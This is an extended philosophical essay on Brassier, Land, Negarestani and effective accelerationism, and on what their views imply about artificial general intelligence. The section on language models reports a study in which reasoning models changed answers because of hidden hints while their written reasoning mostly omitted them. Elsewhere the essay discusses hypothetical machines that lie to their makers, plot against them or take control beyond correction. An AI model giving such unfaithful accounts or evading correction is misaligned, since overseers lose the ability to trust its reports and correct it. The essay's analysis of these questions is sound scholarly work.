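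A limited company gives some idea of how something might be an agent without having a self. It can sign a contract and break it, and a court can hold it responsible, though nobody thinks it has an inner self. The comparison is imperfect because a company is responsible only through the people who run it, and whether people have selves is the question in dispute. Brassier still has to explain why a person, rather than a passing state of her brain, is answerable for a promise she made last year. Sellars could say that other people treat her as the same person over time and hold her to the promise. If that is enough, Land was wrong to think that giving up the self means giving up agency.

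### Prometheanism

Brassier applied these ideas to politics in "Prometheanism and its Critics" (2014). The name comes from Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Le quotes Brassier's definition of Prometheanism as the view that we have "no reason to assume a predetermined limit" on what people can achieve or on how far they can remake themselves and their world.

Brassier's main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who worried about the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Dupuy thought human life depends on a delicate balance between what we make and what we receive, such as birth and death, and that engineers who tried to make everything would destroy it. Brassier asks where the line between the two is supposed to fall. Pain during surgery seemed an unavoidable part of being human until surgeons began to use ether in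 1846, and the fact that people had always suffered it was no reason to keep suffering it.

He also suspects that the objection relies on religion. If God made the world according to a plan, we might do wrong by altering it, but if nobody made it, there is no plan to violate. Sellars had denied that any experience could support our knowledge without itself being open to question. Brassier similarly denies that any fact about the human condition can by itself settle what we are permitted to change.

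This is a good answer to people who think human nature is sacred, but it doesn't answer those who think a particular change is dangerous. Someone can believe there are no fixed limits and still refuse to release an organism whose effects nobody can predict. Dupuy's worry that engineers would deliberately build things that surprised them is partly about this kind of danger. Brassier's own standard also leaves room for caution, since he wants people who have understood themselves to "refashion the world to make it amenable to rational ends" and doesn't ask them to make every change that becomes possible.

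Critics have accused Brassier of neglecting how people could bring about such a world. Le cites Negarestani's earlier complaint that Brassier trusted science to coexist peacefully with capitalism, though science depends on money that comes with commercial aims. Le thinks even the later essay is more about understanding ourselves than about changing the world.

### Left accelerationism

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who both spoke at Goldsmiths, tried to supply the missing politics. In their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), they complained that "the future has been cancelled" (quoted in *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*). They thought capitalism now held technology back, and they wanted the left to use technology to get beyond capitalism.

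Williams accuses Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In physics, a change of direction counts as acceleration even when speed stays the same. Capitalism can keep speeding up, but it always moves towards more accumulation, and Williams wants people to be able to choose a different direction. He similarly criticizes Land's idea of freedom as negative, because it consists only in the absence of interference with capital. Williams prefers the positive freedom he finds in Kant and Brassier, which people gain by governing themselves with rules they can justify instead of being controlled by their impulses.

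Left accelerationists hope to take over the existing systems of finance, production and logistics and put them to collective use. *Escape Velocities* gives the example of Cybersyn, a project of Salvador Allende's government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. It combined an economic simulator, software to monitor factory performance, an operations room, and a network of telex machines connected to a single mainframe computer. Williams thinks planners will have to experiment and model a range of outcomes rather than predict everything, because complex systems can magnify tiny differences.

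Land thinks this politics rests on a mistake. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he denies that anyone can separate the destruction of capitalism from its intensification, since capitalism constantly destroys and rebuilds itself. "Capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could," he writes. His claim is too strong if it means that only the pursuit of profit drives technology, because governments paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet. But these examples don't show that a whole society could choose the direction of its technology, and Cybersyn ended with the coup of 1973, before it had much chance to prove itself. Williams himself says in a later paper, *Strategy Without a Strategiser*, that such a politics has to move from "mere idealist assertion" to means and methods.

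Williams treats Brassier as an ally who wants to accelerate knowledge, while Williams himself and Srnicek want to accelerate social change. Peter Wolfendale, the third neorationalist, also connects the two projects. In a talk abstract that appears in After Nature's *Prometheanism and Rationalism* (2016), he defines Prometheanism partly by its opposition to "normative naturalism", roughly the idea that nature determines how we ought to live.

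### What follows for artificial intelligence

Brassier's talk and essays are mainly about human thought and politics. Readers have to infer any conclusion about AI from them, and Negarestani later developed such inferences at book length.

This suggests that intelligence in the full sense requires a mind to be answerable to reasons as well as good at achieving its goals. Bostrom's definition covers only the achievement of goals. A thermostat has something like a goal and usually achieves it, but it makes no claims and can't consider an objection. From Sellars's point of view, a far more capable machine could still be unable to do either.

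Nothing in Sellars restricts thinking to human beings, though. If thoughts depend on the roles they play, silicon can play those roles as well as neurons can, just as a chess bishop can be made of ivory or wood. It is hard to tell when a machine has gone beyond trained responses. A machine that produced a justification whenever someone asked might still be like the clock, corrected only by its engineers. It would be better evidence if its justifications affected what it did next. For example, after reporting that a sensor was broken, it should stop relying on that sensor in its plans.

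But a good paperclip maximiser would pass that test, since it needs accurate beliefs to make paperclips. It could be answerable to reasons about every matter of fact and never treat an objection to making paperclips as a reason to stop. Sellars's argument about knowledge doesn't exclude such a mind. To exclude it, Brassier would have to show that a mind can't be answerable for its beliefs unless it is also answerable for its goals. His talk of "rational ends" suggests he thinks goals are open to reasons, but that claim goes beyond Sellars's argument.

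Land and a follower of Brassier could agree that a paperclip maximiser lacks something a full intelligence should have, but they would disagree about what. For Land, it fails to put its own intelligence above the purpose someone gave it. A follower of Brassier would say that it can't ask whether its purpose is justified, and would say the same of a machine that cared only about becoming more intelligent.

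### Land's likely answer

Land's writings suggest he would call norms themselves products of selection. On this view, communities whose members asked one another for reasons built better tools and won more wars, so the habit spread. If another way of processing information does better, it will replace the habit, and no argument will prevent this. Land's early essays on Kant already treated the authority of reason as the result of a struggle. Mackay and Brassier describe his view that reason is the instrument of a deeper cunning, and they quote his question: "If reason is so secure, legitimate, supersensibly guaranteed, why all the guns?"

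A more careful version of this answer draws on Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars and argued that natural selection can itself explain what it is for something to be correct. A bee's dance is mistaken when it sends other bees to the wrong place, because dances survived by sending bees to the right place. If all norms are like this, selection explains both why we have standards and what they are, and Brassier's case against Land is much weaker.

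Brassier can accept the history and still distinguish the origin of a norm from its justification. Natural selection helped give us the ability to count, but it doesn't make 7 + 5 equal 12, and a tribe that prospered while believing the answer was 13 would still have been wrong. People can also use standards that selection gave them to question its other products. For example, we learned by reasoning that the earth moves, despite a strong natural impression that it doesn't.

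He can also object that if Land presents the claim that norms are products of selection as true, he is asking readers to accept it because of the evidence, and so relies on the practice he is trying to explain away. Land might reply that experiments settle such questions without anyone's agreement. But a failed experiment refutes a theory only because the theory implied a different result, and someone has to recognise that the theory and the result are incompatible. The same difficulty affects Land's argument about Gandhi's second pill, where he claims that only one side can think the problem through without contradicting itself. Contradicting oneself is a fault in the space of reasons, but selection doesn't always eliminate those who do it.

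Brassier's reply counters the claim that reasons are nothing but the effects of selection, but not the prediction that beings who care about reasons will lose to beings who don't. Land could make that prediction and give good evidence for it without contradicting Sellars, because beings can be right about reasons and still die out.

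## Reza Negarestani's account of general intelligence

Reza Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) works out what Brassier's philosophy implies about AI, which Brassier had left to his readers. Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, had also started close to Land, and his earlier *Cyclonopedia* (2008), a mixture of horror fiction and theory, owed a great deal to Land. Over the next ten years he turned to Sellars, Hegel and the American philosopher Robert Brandom, and he came to think that Land and Bostrom both misunderstood general intelligence.

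### Being human as a commitment

Negarestani first set out his new position in a two-part essay about human beings. *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (Negarestani, 2014) treats being human as a commitment. Anyone who makes a commitment takes on others, some perhaps without noticing. A man who promises to look after a friend's dog has also committed to buying food and cancelling his weekend away. If he refuses everything that follows from the promise, he has not really made it.

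In Negarestani's view, the ability to give and ask for reasons distinguishes humans from other sentient animals. Committing ourselves to being human therefore means committing ourselves to reasoning, which may overturn what we thought we were. For example, many philosophers who defined human beings by their reason also denied that women fully possessed it. Anyone who took that definition seriously eventually had to abandon the belief that women met it less fully than men.

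Negarestani expects such revisions to continue without limit. *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (Negarestani, 2014) borrows Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. The sea washes away each portrait of the human, and later portraits may have so few familiar features that we could ask whether to keep calling them human. Negarestani calls this process inhumanism and thinks it follows from taking humanism seriously.

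Negarestani argues that traditional humanists and anti-humanists such as Land both wrongly assume that human beings have a fixed nature, which humanists want to protect and anti-humanists want to be rid of. *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (Negarestani, 2022), a short summary of the essay, describes being human as a "transferable right", which an animal or a machine could acquire by becoming responsible for its judgements. We would then have to let it do what it thought right. "Liberate that which liberates itself from you," he writes, though he adds that he now has objections to the piece.

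Peter Wolfendale, whom Negarestani thanks in a note to the essay, defends a similar position. In "The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens" (2019), he separates rational agency, which humanists were right to value, from the species that happens to have it. This fits his view that nature doesn't determine how we ought to live, which implies that we can't infer what we must remain from our biology, or what should replace us from natural selection.

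Negarestani reverses Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. He writes that "to be free one must be a slave to reason", because someone who acts on whatever desires he happens to have is not governing himself. He also says that "reason's main objective is to maintain and enhance itself", which is close to Land's view of intelligence. But Land judges an improvement by whether it survives competition, whereas Negarestani thinks only further reasoning can show whether reasoning has improved.

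### Mind as something one does

In *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani defines mind by what it does, much as a chess piece is a bishop because of the part it plays in the game. A 2019 review in the online journal Triple Ampersand traces this approach to the later work of the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who stressed the social side of how minds function.

Defining mind this way raises the question of which functions matter. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le 2019), a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, describes Negarestani's objection to what he calls the flat picture, on which any process that handles information counts as a mind to some degree. Brassier had also objected that everything would think a little on this picture. Negarestani thinks a mind needs a language and other speakers.

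Negarestani approaches these requirements by asking how someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to be an artificial agent with at least all the capacities of a human one. *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* asks whether such a machine should resemble us. He answers that it should share the capacities that all reasoning requires, but need not share our bodies, senses or history. The two are hard to tell apart, since we may mistake a feature particular to human experience for something every mind must have.

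Le reports the book's example about time. We find it natural that disorder grows, because we remember the past and see cups break but never mend themselves. But Boltzmann's statistics work in both directions, so by themselves they would lead us to expect more disorder in the past as well as in the future, and the past's order needs explaining. Negarestani concludes that our ordinary sense of time can hide a problem by making part of it seem obvious. He thinks people who imagine an utterly alien superintelligence are especially likely to give it human features by accident, because they have never tried to separate those features from the ones a mind needs.

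### Brandom and the rules of inference

Negarestani takes his account of language from Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas into a theory called inferentialism. According to Brandom, we understand a claim by knowing what follows from it, what would justify it, and what it rules out. A speaker who says "this kettle is copper" is committed to its being metal. Good grounds for the claim, such as the maker's stamp, entitle her to it. She can't also be entitled to say that the kettle is made entirely of wood.

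When someone speaks, her listeners keep a kind of score by noting what she has committed herself to and deciding whether she is entitled to it.

The rules of inference can turn out to be wrong. Brandom imagines a community that calls anything sour an acid and believes that acids turn litmus paper red. One day they find a sour liquid that turns it blue. Their rules commit them to saying that the liquid will turn the paper red, but they can see that it hasn't. They have to change the rules, and so change what they mean by "acid". In this account, anyone who uses concepts may have to revise them, because the world can reveal a conflict between commitments that seemed compatible.

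### Hegel's Geist

The "spirit" in Negarestani's title translates Hegel's word *Geist*. Hegel used it for mind as something people achieve together by recognising one another as answerable to reasons. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) he describes it as "the I that is we and the we that is I".

In Hegel's best-known illustration, a master wants recognition and forces his servant to give it. But he regards the servant as little more than a tool, so the servant's recognition can't satisfy him. He needs recognition from someone whose judgement he respects.

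Brandom explains the point with chess. A person becomes a good player only if players she recognises as good also recognise her as good. Her own belief isn't enough, and neither is praise from beginners. Brandom thinks that being responsible for a claim works similarly. A speaker chooses what to say but not what follows from it, and other people can hold her to consequences she hadn't foreseen.

This seems right about promises and titles such as "champion", but less obviously right about being good at something. A woman alone on an island could play chess superbly against a computer, and a hermit could calculate correctly for years. Negarestani can reply that both learned standards from other people before they were alone. That is true of every human we know of, but it doesn't rule out that something could acquire standards in another way.

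### The automaton's education

Negarestani uses an imaginary automaton called Kanzi to describe how a machine might acquire a mind. It is named after a bonobo who picked up a system of symbols while researchers were trying to teach it to his adoptive mother, Matata.

At the start, Kanzi has sensors and a few preferences, such as staying intact. Negarestani imagines it watching a scene from the opening of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a monkey appears from behind a bush, approaches a monolith and makes a noise. Kanzi has none of these concepts, so it registers something grey and fuzzy appearing from behind something else fuzzy, approaching a black shape and making a noise. Like many animals, it can tell that one patch is behind another, remember that one impression followed another, and prepare for the next.

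Kanzi then gets a device for making sounds and meets two automata, Sue and Matata, who can already talk. They make particular sounds when the grey thing moves, and Kanzi learns to connect those sounds with its own impressions. Sometimes they report something different from what Kanzi sensed, perhaps because they were on the other side of the bush. Kanzi can now begin to distinguish how things look from how they are. It can also consider what it would have sensed from somewhere else, and see itself as one observer among several.

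Kanzi's sounds are still labels at this stage. An animal's alarm call may reliably accompany a predator without indicating what kind of predator it is or where. Once Kanzi divides its continuous noise into separate units and combines them by rules, it can say that the grey thing *was* behind the bush and *is now* beside the black shape. It can also describe situations it is not sensing.

Once Kanzi has the rules of inference, it can make claims in Brandom's sense. It knows what follows from what it says, and Sue and Matata can challenge it. Finally, it can apply the same practice to itself by describing its own preferences, asking why it has them, and changing them. Negarestani thinks Kanzi then has a history as well as a past, because it can treat what has happened to it as something to judge and alter.

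The story shows clearly what each new ability adds, but Sue and Matata can already reason when it begins. It therefore explains how a newcomer might join a community of reasoners, but not how the first such community arose. It also describes only one route to general intelligence, and Negarestani needs to show that there are no others.

His best reason for thinking so is that Kanzi, if left alone, could not distinguish being right from seeming right to itself. But if Kanzi expected the grey thing to come out from behind the bush and nothing came, it would have evidence that its expectation was false. Negarestani could answer that a failed prediction merely changes what the machine does next, as a cold room changes what a thermostat does, and that treating the failure as a mistake requires a standard. This is a good point about knowledge, but it doesn't show that a machine on its own would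 make worse predictions.

### Why a lone maximiser falls short

On Negarestani's account, a paperclip maximiser that had never belonged to a community would have signals and labels but no concepts. If it also treated its goal as beyond question, it would lack the last thing Kanzi learned. He thinks people who tell the usual stories about superintelligence overlook this because they give the machine advanced abilities, such as negotiating, threatening and plotting, without asking what self-knowledge these require. For example, a machine that lies to its makers must know what they believe and how its behaviour will look to them.

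Plotting against people plausibly requires understanding them, but a machine could learn about people from people and still have no goal except making paperclips. Negarestani's most important claim therefore concerns the goals of machines that have joined the practice of giving reasons. In a passage that Le quotes, he says their ideals "will necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". Le takes this to mean that we need not fear a malevolent AGI.

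The case of the acid shows why this doesn't follow. Brandom's chemists had to revise their concept because two of their commitments conflicted with what they saw. It is hard to think of a discovery that would conflict in the same way with the goal of making paperclips. A steel shortage would only change the plan. If asked why paperclips were worth making, the machine could truthfully answer that it had no further reason. Other members of the community might then refuse to treat the goal as justified, but the machine wouldn't lose anything it cared about. Some people who reason fluently also keep cruel aims all their lives, although those aims are open to criticism.

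Müller and Cannon similarly distinguish general from merely instrumental intelligence. Orthogonalists can accept how all three philosophers use the word "intelligence" and still fear the machine as an optimiser.

Negarestani's account would trouble them more if it implied a limit on what an optimiser could do. Perhaps a machine that couldn't revise its commitments would never become good at science, because it couldn't rethink its concepts when they failed. But to avoid that limit, the machine would only need to be able to revise concepts such as steel and gravity, not its goal.

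A machine that met all of Negarestani's conditions might not be safe either. In the 2014 essay he describes the revision of humanity by reason as a programme "over which human has no hold". He also thinks we would be obliged to respect the freedom of any machine that qualified. Nothing guarantees that the revised values would include much concern for us, so someone worried about human survival could find this as alarming as a paperclip maximiser.

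### Induction and its limits

Negarestani also argues against the idea that a superintelligence could be just an extremely good predictor, both in an appendix to the book and in an essay on the same problems, *Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind* (2017). In the essay, he names Yudkowsky and the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter among those who model intelligence on induction, or inferring what we haven't observed from what we have.

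Negarestani begins with Hume's problem of induction. In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but it adds nothing to them. An inductive conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so it can be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, we conclude that the sun will rise tomorrow because we have seen it rise many times, but it might not. The Glass Bead essay argues that appealing to probabilities doesn't help, because we would still need a reason to expect that what was frequent in the past will stay frequent.

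Two further puzzles make this worse. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with our memories, so an inductive reasoner has to take its own records on trust. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if we first examine them before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the evidence alone whether emeralds first examined after that date will be green or blue. We prefer "green" because it seems simpler, but Negarestani says simplicity is a practical preference, and a false theory may be simpler than the true one.

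The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required the formula to eventually give the next instance a probability above one half whenever a computable pattern really held. He proved that no computable formula could do this for every such pattern.

A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a learner reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new digit, calculates the probability p that it will be 1. We can build a sequence to defeat it with one instruction: if p is greater than ½, write 0, and otherwise write 1. Take a learner that uses a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, where k is the number of 1s among the first n digits:

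p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

| Digits so far | p | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, repeating forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct digit a better than even chance. A programmer could add a test for alternating digits, but that would create a new learner, and the same instruction, again using Cantor's diagonal method, would produce a new sequence that this learner would fail to predict. The sequence is always computable, because anyone can produce it by running the learner and writing down the opposite of what it predicts.

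Solomonoff found a predictor that learns every computable sequence. It combines the predictions of all possible programs and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. But no computer can run it, since there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an answer. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, relies on this predictor and has the same problem. Any version that a computer can run is a computable learner, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Negarestani adds that a program's length depends on the programming language, which makes the measure of simplicity partly arbitrary.

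The argument proves that no computable learner can master every computable pattern. But Bostrom's superintelligence only has to do much better than humans, and humans face the same limit. If the predictions of a person, or of an academy of scientists who debated every digit, are computable, the same instruction would produce a sequence that they never learned to predict. Negarestani can't easily reply that human thought isn't computable, because he believes that machines could do it and says that computation could model virtually anything.

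Putnam thought a scientist could do better by trying hypotheses as people proposed them and keeping each one until it failed. If anyone ever proposed the true pattern, she would eventually settle on it. This supports Negarestani's view that intelligence needs several ways of inquiring, including ways of coming up with ideas. But if a program supplies the proposals, the program and the scientist's method together form one computable learner, which will also fail to learn the pattern in some sequence.

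Negarestani therefore has a good argument against the view that a single formula for prediction could be a complete and universal mind. The argument is much weaker against Bostrom, whose definition of intelligence includes planning as well as prediction and doesn't specify a method. A paperclip maximiser could use as many methods of inquiry as Negarestani requires. Putnam's result also applies whatever a machine's goals are, so a machine devoted to human welfare would have the same blind spots as a paperclip maximiser.

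### Le's defence of Land

The book never mentions Land, but Le thinks Land is its main target and finds ten objections to him in it. Le is partly right, because Negarestani repeatedly attacks people who reduce reason to natural processes or welcome a posthuman future through capitalism, and Land does both. But the appendix targets a different group, and Thomas Moynihan, another reviewer, connects the book with talk of self-improving superintelligence more generally.

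Le then replies on Land's behalf, using drafts of *Crypto-Current*, a book Land began publishing online in 2018. Land's main example is Bitcoin. A digital currency has to stop people from spending the same coin twice, which banks do by checking their own records. Bitcoin instead keeps a public list of payments on many computers. Computers compete to add new payments by solving puzzles that need a lot of calculation, and the network accepts the list that took the most calculation to produce, so nobody has to trust or persuade anyone else. Le concludes that giving reasons is only one way of separating truth from error, and not the best.

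Bitcoin is very good at settling who has paid whom, but people decided what it should count as a payment, and they have overruled it. In August 2010 someone used a fault in the software to create about 184 billion bitcoins, though there were supposed to be only 21 million, and the network accepted the payment. Within hours, programmers released a corrected version, and users built a new list of payments that left this one out. They could call the original result an error only because they had a standard that the software had failed to meet.

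Le's better argument is that Negarestani's charge of parochialism also applies to Negarestani. Negarestani warns against mistaking local human features for requirements of any mind, but language and social life might be local features too. Le mentions neural networks as an alternative to rules and symbols. AlphaZero, a program from 2017, is a good example. Given only the rules of chess, it learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. This shows that a machine can become extremely capable at something without a community to correct it, though not that a machine could learn everything alone, since chess is a small world with a clear test of success.

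Le also repeats Land's argument that intelligence is what we really want, because every goal requires it. He adds that a sufficiently reflective machine would realise this and devote itself to improving its own mind. He suggests that argument won't settle the dispute between Land and Negarestani and that "only time will tell".

### Negarestani's reply

Negarestani has since attacked Land by name and answered Le. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, which Triple Ampersand published in December 2025, is a text he wrote for a talk. He warns at the beginning that it won't be polite, and much of it is abuse of Land's style, politics and admirers. Its main argument is that selection can explain why something exists but can't justify it.

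Negarestani first denies that we can infer from survival what a process was selecting for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and both features have survived, but natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped. Similarly, a firm may outlast its rivals because it is clever, because it is lucky, or because it has bribed officials. Land can't treat the winners of capitalist competition as the most intelligent until he shows that competition was selecting for intelligence.

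Negarestani makes the same kind of objection to prices. A price records what people paid, which depends partly on who had money and who had no choice. It may be useful evidence, but someone has to decide what it is evidence of.

Negarestani answers the claim that we really want Pythia by saying that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen. This is an effective reply to both Land and Le. Likewise, if a machine needed intelligence to make paperclips, it wouldn't follow that it really wanted intelligence. The analogy therefore helps Bostrom, whom Negarestani also opposes, because it depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals.

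Negarestani also thinks people can change what gets selected. He takes this idea from Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who wrote a general theory of organisation and thought that selection depends on an environment that people can redesign. Negarestani illustrates the need for rules with a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the other, they will starve. They need a procedure for sharing the forks, and competing harder for them won't produce one.

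Negarestani replies that when Le says "only time will tell", he is giving a reason while pretending that reasons are obsolete. This criticism is fair if Le means that we should believe whatever wins. But Le may just be predicting that argument won't decide the outcome, and he might be right about that.

Negarestani extends his criticism to runaway AI. He says a machine that we could only admire, fear or obey would be "a sovereign", and he refuses to call it intelligent because we couldn't question or correct it. Being able to question and correct a machine is a reasonable condition for giving it authority, but a machine might take control without being given authority.

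### Whether language models give reasons

Negarestani's book came out just before large language models became widely known. These models learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers then correct their answers. They do much of what Brandom describes. A chatbot that says a kettle is copper will normally agree that the kettle conducts electricity, explain how one could check, and withdraw the claim if someone points out a mistake. Its training is in some respects like Kanzi's time with Sue and Matata, since it learns from speakers who can already reason.

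The previous section suggested testing whether a machine's justifications affect what it does next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

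This needn't trouble a follower of Sellars, because the school method does justify the answer, and a person who cites that method isn't reporting on her neurons either. In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a more awkward result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models' stated reasons left out the hint that had changed their answer, so refuting those reasons might not have changed it back.

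People also invent reasons for their actions, so doing this doesn't by itself exclude the models, both of which are now old. But other people can remember what someone said and hold her to it next week. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next can't be responsible for an earlier promise in that way. Giving it a memory would help, though it would still have little to lose by breaking its word. For now, the company that runs it usually has to answer for what it says.

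In the 2025 text, Negarestani does not treat current models as reasoning agents. He says we can describe where a model came from, but the model doesn't remember its origins, and it projects futures that it "cannot want". He offers no experiments to support this, and it is unclear what would show that a machine wants something if persistent and flexible pursuit of a goal would not.

A later piece in Triple Ampersand, *A Darkness unto Itself*, keeps the book's standard for general intelligence but no longer treats the book's picture of development as a forecast. It proposes that, in current systems, "operational agency can intensify without the rational integration associated with sapience". This concedes a lot to orthogonalists. If it is right, machines may become very good at acting in the world without anything like Kanzi's education, and Negarestani's claim that their ideals would be open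 to reasons would not apply to them.

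## Effective accelerationism and what it took from Land

Negarestani rejected Land's ideas, but some technologists on Twitter adopted a few of them in a more optimistic form. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), dates from May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it and invited others to join. He later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. But he and another founder, known as bayeslord, soon developed a theory that life, intelligence and markets all grow out of one tendency in physics, and argued that people should advance it.

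### The founders and their opponents

The name is a jab at effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them worry about AI. Mother Jones called e/acc a repudiation of effective altruism, because accelerationists would rather reinvest technology fortunes in technology companies than give them to charity.

In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord published the theory's main early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points they described as quickly put together. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. In *Ep 76* of his podcast *American Optimist*, Lonsdale introduces Verdon as a former head of quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's experimental laboratory, who left to start the computing company Extropic.

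By then the movement had well-known sympathisers, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up funder Y Combinator. The New Atlantis explains the movement's appeal as a reaction to a change of mood among technologists. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Accelerationists found it strange that technologists were so afraid of what their own industry was making. They called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

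The founders don't reject all work on safety. Bayeslord wrote that "reliability engineering is valuable work", although he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". This separates them from Land, because engineers can make a powerful machine reliable only if it keeps doing what they built it to do, and Land thinks a superintelligence would not.

### What England's physics covers

Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. When an engine or an animal uses it, most of it ends up as heat spread through the surroundings, which raises entropy. Physicists call this dissipation. The American physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter continually driven by an outside source of free energy can settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well, a process known as dissipative adaptation. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord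 take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

England started from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(backwards) / P(forwards) = e^(−ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy a process produces, k is Boltzmann's constant, and P(backwards) is the chance of the process undoing itself if we reversed the velocity of every particle. Suppose a billiard ball weighing 170 grams rolls at 5 metres a second and friction brings it to a stop. The ball gives the table about 2 joules of heat, so at room temperature ΔS/k is about 5 × 10²⁰. The chance of the table returning that heat and sending the ball back is e to the power of minus that number, so we never see it happen.

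England extended the relation to compare two possible outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting point. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post by a critic of e/acc who found no mistakes in England's derivation, breaks the result into four terms. Other things being equal, A is more likely than B if:

- A is closer to thermal equilibrium
- the change that leads to A is more likely to reverse itself, which usually means it is less complicated
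- the system dissipates more work, on average, in reaching A
- the amount of work it dissipates varies less from one route to another

Verdon and bayeslord rely on the third term, dissipated work. It appears in an exponent, but the other terms also affect the odds exponentially and can outweigh it. The first two terms lower the odds of living things. A tree, for example, is far from equilibrium and takes a great many steps to grow from a seed.

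The critic argues that a tree eventually turns the sunlight it captures into heat, but that sunlight would also become heat if it fell on bare soil. Dissipation is therefore about the same with or without the tree, and gives the tree no advantage. Similarly, Mercury has no life, but although it is much smaller than Earth, it is so much closer to the sun that it receives roughly the same total sunlight.

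A tendency towards more dissipation would not favour a one-megawatt data centre over a one-megawatt electric heater. Both turn a million joules into heat every second, so in the same surroundings they produce entropy at the same rate.

England's result also applies only to systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and have something outside doing work on them. The Earth qualifies because the sun shines on it. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy, so Verdon and bayeslord can't use the result to say what the universe as a whole favours.

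Even setting this aside, the critic argues that the futures producing the most entropy are those in which matter falls into black holes. A kilogram of sugar releases about 16 million joules when burned or digested, which at room temperature produces about 4 × 10²⁷ k of entropy. If the same kilogram fell into a black hole with ten times the mass of the sun, entropy would rise by about 10⁴⁸ k, more than 10²⁰ times as much. A civilisation might one day feed black holes faster than nature does, but this is not the future accelerationists have in mind.

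England's work may still help explain how life could arise from simple chemicals in the right conditions. Even with his general result, someone has to study the chemistry in detail to find out whether particular conditions are right.

### From evolution to free markets

The *Notes* then apply the idea on larger scales. Evolution favours whatever copies itself well. Intelligence has a similar effect but works faster, because an animal that notices a pattern can find food now instead of waiting for its descendants to evolve. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people, and they compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so Verdon and bayeslord call it a form of intelligence.

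They support competition with a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, it says that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose a third of a population grows by 1 per cent a year, a third by 3 per cent and a third by 5 per cent. The average is 3 per cent and the variance is

(0.02² + 0² + 0.02²) / 3 ≈ 0.00027

so the average growth rate at first rises by about 0.027 percentage points a year, as the fastest growers become a larger share of the whole. If everyone grew at 3 per cent, selection would have nothing to choose between. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that regulators slow progress when they make everyone behave alike.

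Under Fisher's theorem, anything that multiplies is fit, whether or not it is useful to anyone else. On Alexander's lake, a farm without a filter always earns more than a farm with one. If the richer farms expand, farms without filters will fill the lake, and all of them will end up poor.

Selection also requires survivors. An economy can improve even when many start-ups fail, because other people are still there to learn from the failures. People who want to slow AI down mainly fear a failure that nobody could recover from. An accelerationist has to argue that such a failure is very unlikely, and Fisher's theorem is irrelevant to that argument.

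Verdon and bayeslord then argue that governments can't steer a civilisation because their models are too simple, their information is incomplete, they can use only plans that people can understand, and corruption at the top spreads to everything below. This is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, and it is persuasive about governments that try to set every price. But a government can ban lead in petrol without a model of the whole economy, and many proposals for AI are similarly limited rules.

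The same reasoning also undermines the founders' confidence that civilisation will turn out well if left alone. If it is too chaotic for anyone to control, it is probably too chaotic for anyone to know how it will turn out. Verdon and bayeslord themselves describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

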